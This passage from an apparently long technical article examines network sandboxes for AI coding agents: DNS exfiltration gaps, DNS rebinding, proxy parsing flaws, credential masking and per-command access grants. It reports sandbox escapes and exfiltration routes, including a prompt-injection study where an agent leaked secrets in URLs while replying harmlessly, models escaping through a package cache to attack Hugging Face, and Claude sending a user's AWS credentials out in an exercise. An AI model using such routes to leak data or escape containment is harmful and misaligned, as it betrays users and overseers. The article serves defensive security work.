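- **15 April:** AWS blocks the channel.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap and reported it on the day AWS announced the withdrawal. Its researchers had noticed that the virtual machine held an address for uploading logs to Amazon's S3 storage. Uploading there requires looking up S3's hostname, so they tested whether the machine could look up other names too.

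In its public statement, AWS also said that DNS was on because Sandbox mode had to reach S3. That explains why the machine needed a resolver, but not why the resolver answered for every domain on the internet, since reaching S3 requires looking up only Amazon's own names.

A test of the repaired service supports this. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tried all three modes on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, the names of AWS services still resolved, while those of Google and GitHub did not. Of the four AWS services tested, the code could connect only to S3. (BeyondTrust dates the fix to 15 April and Gebala to before 7 April, when Unit 42 published, so the test followed the fix on either account.) *Resource management*, in AWS's documentation for the service, now describes Sandbox mode as having limited access to AWS services, including S3.

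The damage from a DNS channel depends on what the sandbox can read, and customers may have given theirs too much access. Code Interpreter uses an AWS role, a set of permissions that determines which of the customer's data it can open. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 bucket in the account and every password in its secrets store. Unit 42 adds that people often attach powerful roles to a sandbox because they trust the label "sandbox".

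#### The mode that AWS recommended

While Sandbox mode still had the gap, AWS directed customers who wanted complete isolation to VPC mode. Gebala's VPC had no internet gateway or other route out, and connections to outside hosts timed out as expected. Outside names still resolved, however, because a VPC comes with an Amazon-run resolver that can reach the internet even when the VPC cannot.

Gebala then added Amazon's DNS firewall, with one rule that allowed names under `amazonaws.com` and another that blocked all others. The same code in the same network could no longer look up outside names. Gebala had not set up a server to receive stolen data, so the test shows only that queries could get out before the firewall was added. But BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already received data over the equivalent path in Sandbox mode.

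AgentCore also provides access to S3, so blocking DNS lookups does not block every way for data to leave. Gebala points out that a hijacked agent in Sandbox mode might copy data to an attacker's S3 bucket if its role permits it, though he did not test this. Restricting the role to the customer's own buckets would prevent such copying.

### A gap that came back

A later release can undo a fix that closed a DNS channel. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a case in the sandbox where Anthropic's hosted Claude service runs code. Zenity Labs, a security company, reported the channel on 28 November 2025, and a repeat test on 12 December confirmed that Anthropic had closed it. The same setup worked again in May 2026.

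Anthropic closed the new report as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported the reopened channel. According to Zenity Labs, a newer deployment had reintroduced the fault.

Web traffic from this sandbox went through a proxy that correctly refused unlisted hosts, so a test of the proxy alone would have passed before and after the regression. Catching the regression requires a separate DNS test. For example, a developer can look up a fresh name under their own domain from inside the sandbox and check that the query never reaches the domain's name server.

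### When an approved name leads back to the user's machine

Leaving lookups to the proxy closes the DNS channel but creates another problem, because the allowlist contains names and a domain's owner can change the address each name resolves to at any time. In DNS rebinding, the owner points an approved name at an address the sandbox is supposed to block, such as 127.0.0.1, which a machine uses to contact itself.

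An empty network namespace does not prevent this, because the proxy makes the connection from outside it. Suppose a developer approves `docs.attacker.example`, which resolves to an ordinary web server, and the owner then changes its address to 127.0.0.1. When a sandboxed command requests a tunnel to that name, the proxy finds the name on the allowlist, looks it up and connects to the developer's own machine. The command can then use a local service, such as a debugger or a database, that it could not have reached directly.

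TLS does not prevent this either. A local service has no valid certificate for `docs.attacker.example`, but the client checks the certificate, and here the attacker controls the client and can disable that check.

On a cloud server, the most valuable target may be the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which gives credentials to programs on the machine. Unit 42's researchers used a plain request to such a service to obtain the credentials of an AgentCore environment's role. Since 14 February 2026, AWS has set newly deployed agents to use a version of the service that requires a session token first. This makes theft harder for an attacker who can trigger only simple requests, but a sandboxed program with a tunnel to the service could probably request the token too.

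The attacker needs to control the DNS records of an allowed name. This is unlikely for `pypi.org` but much easier when a user approves an unfamiliar host mid-task or a rule allows every public host.

#### What Claude Code refuses

Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now checks the address first and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. An address counts as local if it belongs to the user's machine, if it is a loopback address like 127.0.0.1, or if it is in the link-local range, which contains the metadata service. The command gets a 403 response that gives the reason, such as the name resolving to a loopback address.

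`localhost` and names ending in `.localhost` may still resolve to loopback. Developers who use other made-up names for local servers, such as `myapp.test`, now have to add the IP address to the allowed list as well, preferably with a port.

The check leaves several cases open:

- An allowed name may resolve to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, so that commands can reach a company's internal servers. An attacker who controls an allowed name can use the same exception to reach other machines on the network.
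- If a command requests an IP address instead of a name, the proxy decides by the allowed list and the permission mode, without this check.
- If connections go on through a company's own proxy, Claude Code skips the check because the company's proxy does the lookup.

The first of these is a deliberate compromise. Many developers need an internal package server every day, and a proxy cannot distinguish a package server from the payroll system by its address in the 10.0.0.0/8 range.

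#### What Codex refuses

Codex is stricter by default. It blocks loopback, link-local and private destinations, even if the hostname matches the allowlist. It also blocks a name if the lookup fails or times out, so an attacker cannot get past the check by making the DNS server slow to answer. A user can make an exception for `localhost` or an exact IP address, but not with a wildcard rule.

A name that resolves to a private address stays blocked, so a developer who needs to reach an internal server may end up turning on `allow_local_binding`, which opens local and private destinations generally. On macOS, that setting also lets DNS queries out through port 53.

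OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and acknowledges that it does not eliminate rebinding. The weakness is the time between checking and connecting. If the proxy looks up a name once for the check and again for the connection, the attacker's DNS server can return a public address the first time and 127.0.0.1 the second. Caching doesn't reliably prevent this, because the domain's owner sets how long resolvers should keep an answer and can choose a very short time.

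### Pinning the address

Pinning removes the second lookup. The proxy looks up the name once, checks the addresses in the answer and connects to one it has checked. If the domain's owner then changes the record, the connection is unaffected.

For a CONNECT tunnel, this is fairly simple in principle. The proxy only has to open a socket to a numeric address, and the client still uses the hostname in its TLS handshake, so certificates work as before. The difficulty is mostly in the software, because many networking libraries accept a hostname and do the lookup themselves, without exposing the result to the code that made the check. OpenAI writes that complete prevention would require carrying the checked addresses through "the transport layer", the part of the program that opens the connection.

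The proxy also has to apply the rule every time it connects. A name can have several addresses, and if one does not respond, any retry has to use an address that passed the check or start again with a new check. Anthropic's documentation does not specify whether Claude Code connects to the address it has checked, so its protection against an address change between the check and the connection is unknown.

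Pinning does not work when a company's proxy makes the final connection, because that proxy receives a hostname and does its own lookup. The company's proxy has to check and pin the address.

For users who expect hostile DNS, OpenAI recommends further limits at a lower layer. A firewall rule could, for example, stop the local proxy from connecting to private and link-local addresses. The firewall checks the numeric address at the moment of connection, so changing a DNS record does not get around the rule. But a rule that blocks all loopback traffic could cut off sandboxed commands from the proxy, because they reach it over loopback.

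## 2026: faults in the proxy and in the services it permits

DNS rebinding works because the proxy has the user's full network access and a sandboxed command does not. The proxy also decides where to connect based on text from that command, which an attacker may control.

This makes the proxy the most trusted part of the design. The empty network namespace on Linux and the Seatbelt rule on macOS only force traffic through it. If the proxy parses a hostname incorrectly, or Claude Code misinterprets the user's allowlist, usually nothing later blocks the connection. Claude Code had one flaw of each kind in its first six months with a sandbox. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, publicised both.

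### An empty list that allowed everything

In sandbox-runtime, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox, an empty list of allowed domains gave unrestricted network access on both macOS and Linux. Anthropic had documented that setting as blocking all network access.

The code checked whether the list contained any domains to decide whether to start the filtering proxy, and used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all. This worked when the list contained a domain, but when the list was empty, the code started no proxy and also left the network open. Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions. Any network setting now turns on the restriction, and the proxy starts only if the list contains a domain.

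An attacker needed only an ordinary direct connection to exploit this. Users were unlikely to notice, since a missing restriction blocks nothing and produces no error message.

GitHub user bendrucker raised the problem on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed sandbox-runtime in version 0.0.16 on 24 November and Claude Code in version 2.0.55 on 26 November. The public advisory followed on 4 December and credits bendrucker; GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces it. According to Guan, Claude Code users with an empty list had been exposed since the sandbox's release on 20 October.

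INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10, which is low. That rating is hard to reconcile with the flaw's effect on users who chose an empty allowlist, the strictest setting available, and got no network protection.

### One hostname, read two ways

In the later flaw, the allowlist check and the resolver read the same hostname differently, so the proxy could approve one host and connect to another. Guan says the flaw affected users with a wildcard in their allowlist.

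Guan and Anthropic give slightly different end dates for the flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan says it lasted from the sandbox's release in October 2025 until Claude Code version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic says it added the fix to sandbox-runtime's public code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of its own finding. By either account, versions 2.1.90 and later have the fix.

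Guan published the details on 20 May. He advised anyone who had used a wildcard list on a machine holding credentials to treat the whole period as a possible leak. That means checking old network logs and replacing any keys that sandboxed commands could read.

### The dispute over telling users

Guan accepts Anthropic's timeline but objects to the lack of public notice. Lyons (2026) reported in *Even Claude agrees* that the hostname flaw had no entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, no advisory and no note in Claude Code's changelog. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the fix was in a public repository where "anyone can view" it.

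A change in a public repository is a poor way to warn users, who would have to know that Claude Code contains sandbox-runtime, follow its code and recognise a security fix. An attacker looking for flaws has more reason to do this. The fix was also public for four days before Claude Code users could install it.

Anthropic issued a CVE for the empty-list flaw, but only for sandbox-runtime. It declined to issue another for Claude Code because the cause was in the library. In the release note for Claude Code 2.0.55, Anthropic listed a fix to how the proxy handled DNS but did not mention security. A user could therefore install the update without learning that earlier sessions had been exposed. The update fixes the flaw but does not protect any key that had already been taken from the machine.

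"Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one," Guan told Lyons, because people without a sandbox at least know they have no boundary. This slightly overstates the harm of the hostname flaw, since the sandbox still stopped any program that simply tried to connect to an unlisted server. It fits the empty-list flaw better. People who turned on the sandbox also saw far fewer permission prompts, so they gave up some of their own oversight for a limit that didn't exist.

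Anthropic has not been silent about every sandbox flaw. Two others received CVE entries under Claude Code's own name in 2026, and both involved a trusted program acting on something that a sandboxed one had left behind:

- GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes how Claude Code's unsandboxed process could follow a file-system link created by a sandboxed command, and so write a file outside the project folder without asking the user.
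- GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) concerns a settings file that the Linux sandbox protected only if it already existed when Claude Code started. If it was missing, a sandboxed command could create it and add a hook, which would run with the user's full access after a restart.

Neither fault was in the proxy, but the proxy is in the same position whenever it reads a hostname from a command.

### Parse once, and connect to what was checked

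The hostname flaw belongs to a common type, in which two pieces of code interpret the same text and the security check uses only one interpretation. The general remedy is to interpret the text once and use the result for everything that follows. For a tunnel to `storage.example.com`, a proxy would work like this:

1. It reads the hostname from the request and refuses the request if the name contains anything that a hostname may not.
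2. It converts the name to one standard form, for example lower case with no dot at the end, and discards the original text.
3. It compares this form with the allowed and denied lists, after converting their entries in the same way.
4. It looks up the same form and checks the addresses in the answer.
5. It connects to one of those addresses without a second lookup, which is the pinning that defends against DNS rebinding.

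Discarding the original prevents a later part of the program from using it by mistake. Any approval prompt should show the standard form, so that the user approves the name the proxy will connect to.

Refusing a malformed hostname is safer than repairing it, because a proxy that removes an odd character relies on every other component repairing the name in the same way. Refusal may break some badly written programs, but these should be rare, since ordinary tools send well-formed hostnames.

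Converting hostnames to a standard form matters even more for denied lists than for allowed lists. Suppose a user allows `**.example.com` but denies `ads.example.com`, and the proxy checks the denied list case-sensitively. A request for `ADS.example.com` would then match only the rule that allows it, although DNS treats the two names as the same. The same mistake with an exact entry on an allowed list would only block a legitimate request, and someone would probably report the problem.

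### A recorded approval that the proxy ignored

The same rule applies when a user approves something other than a hostname. Docker's agent sandbox keeps developers' API keys outside the agent's virtual machine. The agent sends a placeholder, which a proxy on the developer's computer replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. A "kit", a packaged agent configuration that may come from a third party, names the domains that should receive the key.

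The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw in how Docker's proxy released keys. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker asked the developer to approve a kit's request for a key and recorded the approved domains. But the proxy checked only that an approval existed for the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. It then sent the key to whatever domains the kit's current version named, without checking them against the approved ones.

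A kit's author could therefore get approval for a harmless version and then change the destination in an update without triggering a new prompt. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. The approval remained in force after he deleted the sandbox.

The domain allowlist would not reliably have stopped the key from leaving, because Kennedy found that a new version of a kit could also add its own server to the list without a prompt. The log would not have helped much either, because it recorded an allowed connection but not the proxy's insertion of a key. Other controls worked. For example, a kit could not impersonate one of Docker's built-in agents.

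Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, and there were no reports of attacks when The Hacker News published its article the next day. Under the current scoring system, Kennedy rates the severity at 6.9 out of 10 and Docker at 5.6. They disagree on whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. For a developer that harm is the main concern, since a thief can use a typical GitHub token to change the owner's code.

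Docker already asked a clear question and stored the answer, so the proxy needed only to compare the stored domains with the new ones and ask again if they differed.

### Faults in the permitted services

Even when a proxy applies its allowlist perfectly, its protection depends on the servers it permits. The uploads to attackers' accounts used services that were working as intended, but a permitted service can also have a fault.

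*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that AIR, an AI security startup, had found a way for code in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, to make an approved server contact one the customer had not approved. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but could not rule it out.

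The flaw is hard to fix at the sandbox because the approved server opens the forbidden connection, as happens with services that fetch pages on request.

A company can run its own package cache, which stores copies of public software so that sandboxes need not contact public registries. But according to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through flaws in the package cache their sandbox allowed them to use, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

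Like a proxy, a package cache runs outside the sandbox, accepts requests from code inside it, and often has its own internet access to fetch new packages. It is also a large general-purpose product, and its operators may not think of it as part of a security boundary. A separate firewall could limit the cache to the few registries it copies, so an attacker who took it over could not connect anywhere else. One lesson in OpenAI's report is the need for controls that do not depend on one another.

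### Sandboxing and testing the proxy

The companies mostly protect their filters by keeping them outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach them. OpenAI also restricts who may connect to Codex's proxy. By default, the proxy accepts connections only from the same machine, but users can change this with a setting whose name begins with `dangerously`. That setting has no effect if the proxy can also pass traffic to Unix sockets, because someone elsewhere on the network might otherwise use the proxy to control Docker or another local service.

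These measures protect the proxy from outsiders, but they do not limit what it could do if an attacker took it over. Chromium sandboxes its network process on macOS, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to sandbox its proxy. An agent's proxy should be easier to confine than a browser's network service, because it needs little beyond its rules, DNS and outgoing connections, and doesn't need access to the user's documents or private keys.

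An attacker is probably less likely to take over one of these proxies than Chromium's network code, which is mostly C++. OpenAI wrote Codex's proxy in Rust and Anthropic wrote sandbox-runtime in TypeScript. Both languages prevent most of the memory errors that let attackers run their own code, but a program written in either can still misread an allowlist or a hostname. Sandboxing the proxy would not have prevented either flaw that Guan publicised, because the proxy must be able to connect to outside servers.

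Tests are a better defence against such mistakes. To test the empty-list setting, a developer only has to start a sandbox with no allowed domains and confirm that a connection fails. Differences in how two components read a hostname are harder to find by hand, because the developer has to think of an unusual name that exposes them. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, is better for finding these differences. A fuzzer could give each name to both the allowlist check and the resolver and report any difference in how they read it.

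OpenAI publishes tests for Codex's Linux sandbox with its source code. Neither company appears to have published results from fuzzing its proxy, but both make the code public, so outsiders can fuzz it themselves. Guan found the empty-list flaw by reading sandbox-runtime's source.

From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, for breaking out of its sandbox. The rules covered the firewall as well as the virtual machine, so reaching a forbidden destination or obtaining a credential that the firewall was meant to keep out of the sandbox also qualified. Vercel required a working demonstration and did not pay for faults found only by analysing code.

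AIR announced its finding six weeks after the challenge closed. It believed that the flaw had existed for a long time, and Vercel still had no fix.

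## Through 2026: proxies that read traffic, hold the credentials and narrow each grant

A local proxy that applies its allowlist perfectly still passes an upload to a stranger's folder on an allowed host such as `storage.example.com`, because the folder's name is inside the encrypted request. During 2026, developers responded by letting the proxy read and alter requests. They also made each grant of access smaller, so that a hijacked command could reach fewer hosts for less time.

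### Decrypting requests at the proxy

TLS termination, in which the proxy poses as the server, depends on a local certificate authority, a signing key that the proxy holds and that programs inside the sandbox trust. When a command uploads a file, the proxy works as follows:

1. It checks the hostname in the CONNECT request against the allowlist and accepts the tunnel.
2. It answers the command's TLS handshake with a certificate for `storage.example.com` that it has signed itself.
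3. It decrypts the request and applies its rules to the method, path, headers and body.
4. It opens a second TLS connection to the real server, checks that server's certificate and sends the request on.

The command receives only the proxy's certificate, so it can no longer detect an impostor server. If the proxy skips the check in step 4, the server's identity goes unverified.

A proxy that reads requests can allow only paths that begin with `/team-a/`, which keeps the report out of a stranger's folder. It can also stop domain fronting by refusing any request whose Host header differs from the approved hostname. On services where a key determines which account receives the data, the proxy has to check the key, as in Anthropic's fix for Cowork.

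Coder's httpjail was an early tool of this kind for coding agents. According to Willison's *httpjail* (2025), the tool's rules are JavaScript expressions or separate programs, so a team can write almost any test. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a research system that treats every web request as a request for permission to perform an operation (the HTTP method) on a resource (the URL). The system also considers the request body.

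AgentBouncer blocks all connections except those to its proxy and to the loopback address. It allows loopback connections because their traffic stays within the development environment, but a service listening on loopback can forward what it receives out of it, as a local DNS resolver does.

A proxy can decrypt traffic without filtering it. Claude Code's experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting makes its built-in proxy terminate TLS. Anthropic added the setting for credential masking, and it doesn't filter content, so the proxy still accepts any path, method and account at a listed host.

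### Programs that reject the certificate

The local certificate authority causes most of the practical trouble. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes for AI agents whose developers had to install their authority in the operating system's list of trusted authorities and in the separate lists that some language runtimes keep. They also had to configure common package managers to use it. A program they missed would reject the proxy's certificate, and its user would see a certificate error even though the server was working properly.

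Some programs accept only certificates that their developers chose, so they reject the proxy's certificate even if its authority is added to the trusted list. The proxy can refuse the connection, which breaks the program, or pass it through unread. Passing it through is safe only for hosts where the path and account don't matter, since a hijacked command could otherwise avoid inspection by rejecting the certificate too.

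Go tools such as GitHub's `gh` may also fail certificate checks in Claude Code's macOS sandbox. Anthropic offers two remedies, both of which loosen the sandbox. Users who run their own decrypting proxy can turn on a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`. For others, Anthropic suggests running these tools outside the sandbox, where the tools have the user's full access.

### Limiting what the proxy can read

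A decrypting proxy holds readable passwords and source code, as well as a signing key. Anyone who steals the key could impersonate websites to every program that trusts it.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that reduces both risks. It runs each agent job in its own virtual machine and creates a new certificate authority for each job. The authority's certificate restricts it to hosts for which the user has supplied a secret, so a stolen key could not sign a valid certificate for the user's bank. By default, the proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic only to those hosts. For other HTTPS hosts, it checks that the name in the TLS handshake matches the name in the CONNECT request, and it refuses connections that use Encrypted Client Hello, which would prevent this check.

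This narrower design gives less control over hosts without a secret. Tracekit Box cannot read the path of a request to such a host, so it cannot distinguish a team's folder from a stranger's. Users can have it decrypt traffic to every allowed host instead, but they then lose the privacy that the narrower design preserves.

Reading a request before the program encrypts it avoids the certificate problem. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a system that attaches probes to the functions programs call to encrypt data. The probes copy the request, so the system needs no keys or certificate authority. A test with a real HTTPS server covered a Python program that used a shared encryption library, a C program with the library built in, and a Go program that used Go's own encryption code. In another test, one process opened two connections and interleaved its writes to them. The system let the harmless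 connection finish and stopped the other before its data reached the server.

The approach needs a suitable probe for each encryption library. A hostile program could include encryption code that no probe covers, so the system would have to block connections whose contents it had not inspected. The system also needs deep access to every program it monitors, which suits a company's servers better than a developer's laptop.

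### Credential masking, from placeholder to token

Credential masking uses a decrypting proxy to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Suppose a developer on Linux has a GitHub access token in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. In Claude Code's settings, the developer masks this variable, names `api.github.com` under `injectHosts`, adds the same host to the domain allowlist and turns on TLS termination. A command that fetches the project's open issues then works like this:

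1. Claude Code starts the command with a placeholder in `GH_TOKEN`, created for this session.
2. The command puts the placeholder in the request's Authorization header, where the token would normally go.
3. The proxy finds `api.github.com` on the allowlist, accepts the tunnel and decrypts the request.
4. It recognises the placeholder, finds the host under `injectHosts` and substitutes the real token.
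5. It encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which receives an ordinary authenticated request.
6. GitHub's answer comes back through the proxy, and the command prints the issues without ever having held the token.

If a hijacked command sends the placeholder to another host, the attacker gets a useless string. The token also stays secret if the developer forgets to turn on TLS termination, although the login fails because the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged.

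Leaving out `injectHosts` is more dangerous, because the proxy then substitutes the token in requests to every host on the allowlist. If the list includes a monitoring service, a hijacked command could send the placeholder to an attacker's account there, and the proxy would fill in the real token. A developer who masks a credential should therefore list the hosts that need it in `injectHosts`.

Claude Code ignores masking settings in a project's own files and accepts them only from the user, the administrator or the command line. Otherwise, a downloaded project could make the proxy send the user's credentials to a host the project's author chose.

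#### Signed requests to AWS

Substitution is harder for Amazon Web Services (AWS), because a request to AWS does not contain the secret key. The program uses the key to sign the request, and AWS recomputes the signature to check it. A command that holds only a placeholder produces a signature that AWS would reject, and the proxy cannot fix this by replacing the placeholder with the real key.

Claude Code's proxy computes a new signature instead. The user has to mask both the secret and the access key ID, which identifies the key in the request. When the proxy finds the ID's placeholder, it signs the request again with the real values. If the user masks only the secret, the proxy cannot detect that the request needs a new signature, and the request fails at AWS.

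The proxy cannot recompute the signatures of streaming uploads or of presigned URLs, which carry their authorisation in the address, so it refuses these requests if a command has signed them with a placeholder.

#### Credentials in files

On Linux, Claude Code can also mask a credential file, so that commands read a copy containing a placeholder. A search pattern can limit the masking to the secret, so that programs can still read the other settings in the file. On macOS, commands cannot read a masked file at all, so tools that log in with it stop working inside the sandbox.

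If the pattern matches nothing in the file, Claude Code by default lets commands on Linux read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be missing. A stricter option blocks the file instead, and is the better choice when the user expects the file to hold a secret.

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent a user's AWS credentials to an outside server. If the user had masked the credentials file, on Linux the server would have received placeholders, and on macOS Claude's command could not have read the file. But Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so the user has to think of each one.

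### Other ways to hold the key

Warski (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat*, reports that both agent sandboxes use a decrypting proxy to replace placeholders with real secrets. Docker's approval flaw showed that such a proxy must also check where it sends those secrets.

A proxy can sometimes add credentials without impersonating a website. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which a helper container beside each agent holds all the keys. To call Anthropic's API, the agent sends its request to an address on its own machine, and the helper adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic. This works for programs that let the user change the server's address, as many API clients do, but a tool with a fixed address would still need a decrypting proxy.

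When several agents share a machine, the proxy must also identify which agent is making each request. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox in which one agent's commands can see the sockets that lead to other agents' proxies. Every connection must therefore present a random token from its own sandbox. Without that check, an agent could connect through another agent's proxy and use its credentials.

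Ghosh's design is stricter than Claude Code's about where the secret may appear. Tracekit Box replaces the placeholder with the secret in only one header, normally Authorization. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request. This prevents a command from, for example, writing the placeholder into a public comment and having the proxy publish the secret. Anthropic's sandbox guide does not mention such a limit.

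Tracekit Box also checks responses, because some servers repeat parts of a request and could return the real secret to the sandbox. The proxy searches responses for the secret in its original form and in common encodings, such as base64, and removes it. To make the search possible, it asks the secret's hosts for uncompressed responses and refuses WebSocket connections to them, so some applications will not work.

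The published tests are encouraging but small. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a process that held no credential made a successful authenticated request to GitHub. A search of 20 environment variables and 12 likely file locations found no secret. All 16 probes gave the expected result, but they would have missed a leak anywhere they didn't search.

All 13 checks that Ghosh ran on a complete system passed, including one in which the proxy supplied a secret to the right host and another in which it blocked the secret in the wrong header. He also fuzzed the code, including the parts that read addresses, TLS messages and secrets. Although the code was designed for hostile input, the fuzzing produced nine findings, all since fixed.

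### What a command can still do without the key

Masking protects secrets from theft but does not protect the project's source code. A command needs the real source files to build or test the program, so Claude Code cannot replace them with placeholders. If the command uploads those files to a stranger's account on an allowed host, the request contains no masked value and the proxy passes it on. The same applies to customer records, design documents and anything else the agent has to read for its work.

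A hijacked command can still use a credential it cannot read. If the GitHub token permits changes to a repository, the command can ask GitHub to make them, and the proxy will authenticate the request. (In Chromium, a hostile script in a bank's page can likewise use a cookie that never enters the renderer.) The attacker loses this ability when the session ends, whereas a stolen token may work for months. A token with few permissions reduces the damage further, because the service enforces the token's limits whatever the proxy does.

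### Rules for methods and paths

Codex's limited mode allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, this mode can allow downloads and block uploads on a host that serves both. On npm's registry, for example, downloading a package takes a GET request and publishing one takes a PUT.

HTTP methods are a rough guide to what a request does. Cloning a repository with git over HTTPS normally requires a POST request, although the user is only downloading. Blocking POST would therefore block the clone, while allowing it for the whole host would also allow uploads. Rules that match both the method and the path can allow only the clone.

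*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy with such rules. Each sandbox has an ordered list of allowed and denied hosts, paths and methods, and the proxy refuses any request the list does not cover. Writing these rules takes more work than listing hostnames because someone has to find out which requests each tool makes. An audit mode helps by recording the requests the rules would have blocked while letting them through.

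Even a detailed rule can fail to cover everything a service offers. In some of the Avalon-M1 training tasks, a model has to repair a program written in Go. The public Go package proxy serves later versions of the program, which may already contain the repair, and copies published under other owners' names. A rule that blocks the original project's path would leave those copies available, so the model might still download the answer. A rule meant to prevent leaks by blocking uploads can fail for the same reason.

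#### Data in the address of a GET request

Even a rule that allows only GET requests lets data out in the URL. A hijacked agent can put part of a private file there, and the attacker can read it in the server's log.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often this worked on an agent that used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, to summarise web pages containing planted instructions to send out a secret. In 423 of 480 runs, the agent sent a request to the researchers' server with the data in the URL. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless. The researchers had given the model the secret directly and few other instructions, so the rate is probably higher than it would be in a well-defended product.

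A proxy could search URLs and bodies for secrets, but it would catch only those it can recognise. In half of their runs, Lan and colleagues had the model split the secret into four parts and send each in a separate request. A filter that looks for a whole key would miss them. But splitting made the attack less reliable. At least one request got out in 60–90% of runs, depending on the setup, compared with 97–100% when the model sent everything at once.

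Their figures for how well splitting a secret hides it are less convincing. They counted the runs in which part of the secret appeared in the first request, and those in which part appeared in any of the first three. The second count should include every run in the first, but they report 26% for the first and 16% for the second. They also tested their content filters only on secrets that the model had not split.

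### Access for one command or one program

An approval usually outlasts the need for it. A developer who allows `files.pythonhosted.org` for one installation normally leaves it open to every later command in the session. Since version 2.1.271, Claude Code has used a narrower approach in its automatic mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

In that mode, Claude attaches a list of hosts to each command that needs access beyond the allowlist. The reviewing model considers the command and the hosts together, so it can check, for example, whether a package installation has a reason to contact a file-sharing site. If it approves, the command can reach those hosts until it finishes, but the approval does not carry over to later commands. Hosts on the denied list stay blocked.

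If the command tries to reach a host not named beforehand, the proxy refuses the connection and Claude can run the command again with the host added. Rerunning it takes time and requires another review. This approach also leaves the decision to a model, and a persuasive instruction may mislead it. The approval covers every process the command starts, so a hostile build script can use any host the installation needs.

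Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. According to OpenAI, that model checks for attempts to send out data or search for credentials, among other dangers. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. The model reviews only actions that would otherwise need approval, so an upload to a host already on the allowlist gets no extra review.

Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while a person outside the virtual machine approves or rejects it. The agent can open at most 30 such requests a minute and have at most 16 waiting at once. These limits make it harder to overwhelm the person with requests, though 16 is still far more than most people would read carefully.

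Another way to narrow access is to grant it only to specific programs. NVIDIA advertises this for OpenShell, its open-source agent sandbox, which keeps its rules in a text file that a team can review like code. With per-program rules, a team could let git contact a code-hosting site without giving the same access to a build script that opens its own connections.

But a build script can often start git and have it do the upload. Rules for language interpreters are even weaker. Python runs whatever script it receives, for example, so a rule that allows Python to connect also allows every Python script in the project to connect. Per-program rules are more useful against unexpected connections than against an attacker who knows which programs have access.

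### Lists that developers cannot widen

Administrators who don't want each developer to decide which hosts are safe can set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` in Claude Code. Claude Code then allows only the hosts in the company's own settings, blocks others without asking the developer, and rejects the lists that Claude attaches to individual commands. A tired developer can no longer approve an attacker's server, but developers have to wait for an administrator whenever a project needs another host.

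Since version 2.1.285, the lock also covers the choice of proxy. When it is on, Claude Code accepts a replacement proxy only from the administrator. Before that version, any settings file, including one inside a downloaded project, could send traffic to a replacement proxy on the same machine and so bypass Claude Code's domain rules. An attacker would still have needed a suitable program listening on the machine.

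A developer can still use personal settings to exempt a command from the sandbox, because Claude Code has no administrator-only lock for `excludedCommands`. The company's list does not limit commands that run outside the sandbox. An administrator who needs a firm boundary therefore has to run Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine that the developer does not control, or filter traffic elsewhere on the network.

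### A connected setup and an offline agent

The strongest limit is to give the agent no network access. Codex's cloud version does this by default after a setup phase that has access. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also removes the secrets the user configured for the environment, so a hijacked agent cannot read them.

The secrets are still present during setup, so a malicious package could send them out along with the source code. A user can reduce this risk by giving setup only the secrets it needs, such as a token that can download private packages but not publish them. The agent also can't install a package the user forgot once the offline phase begins, so the user may have to run setup again.

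The sandboxes described in *Avalon-M1* can change rules between phases without shutting down. The proxy confirms that the stricter policy is in force before the agent's first command runs, so the agent doesn't have the access meant for setup, even briefly.

Agents that must install packages as they work can use an internal copy of a registry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sandboxes that can send package requests to such copies or to selected snapshots, so fewer requests reach outside services. A company that runs an internal copy has another powerful service to protect, as the July 2026 escape through a package cache showed.

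### Tests of the controls

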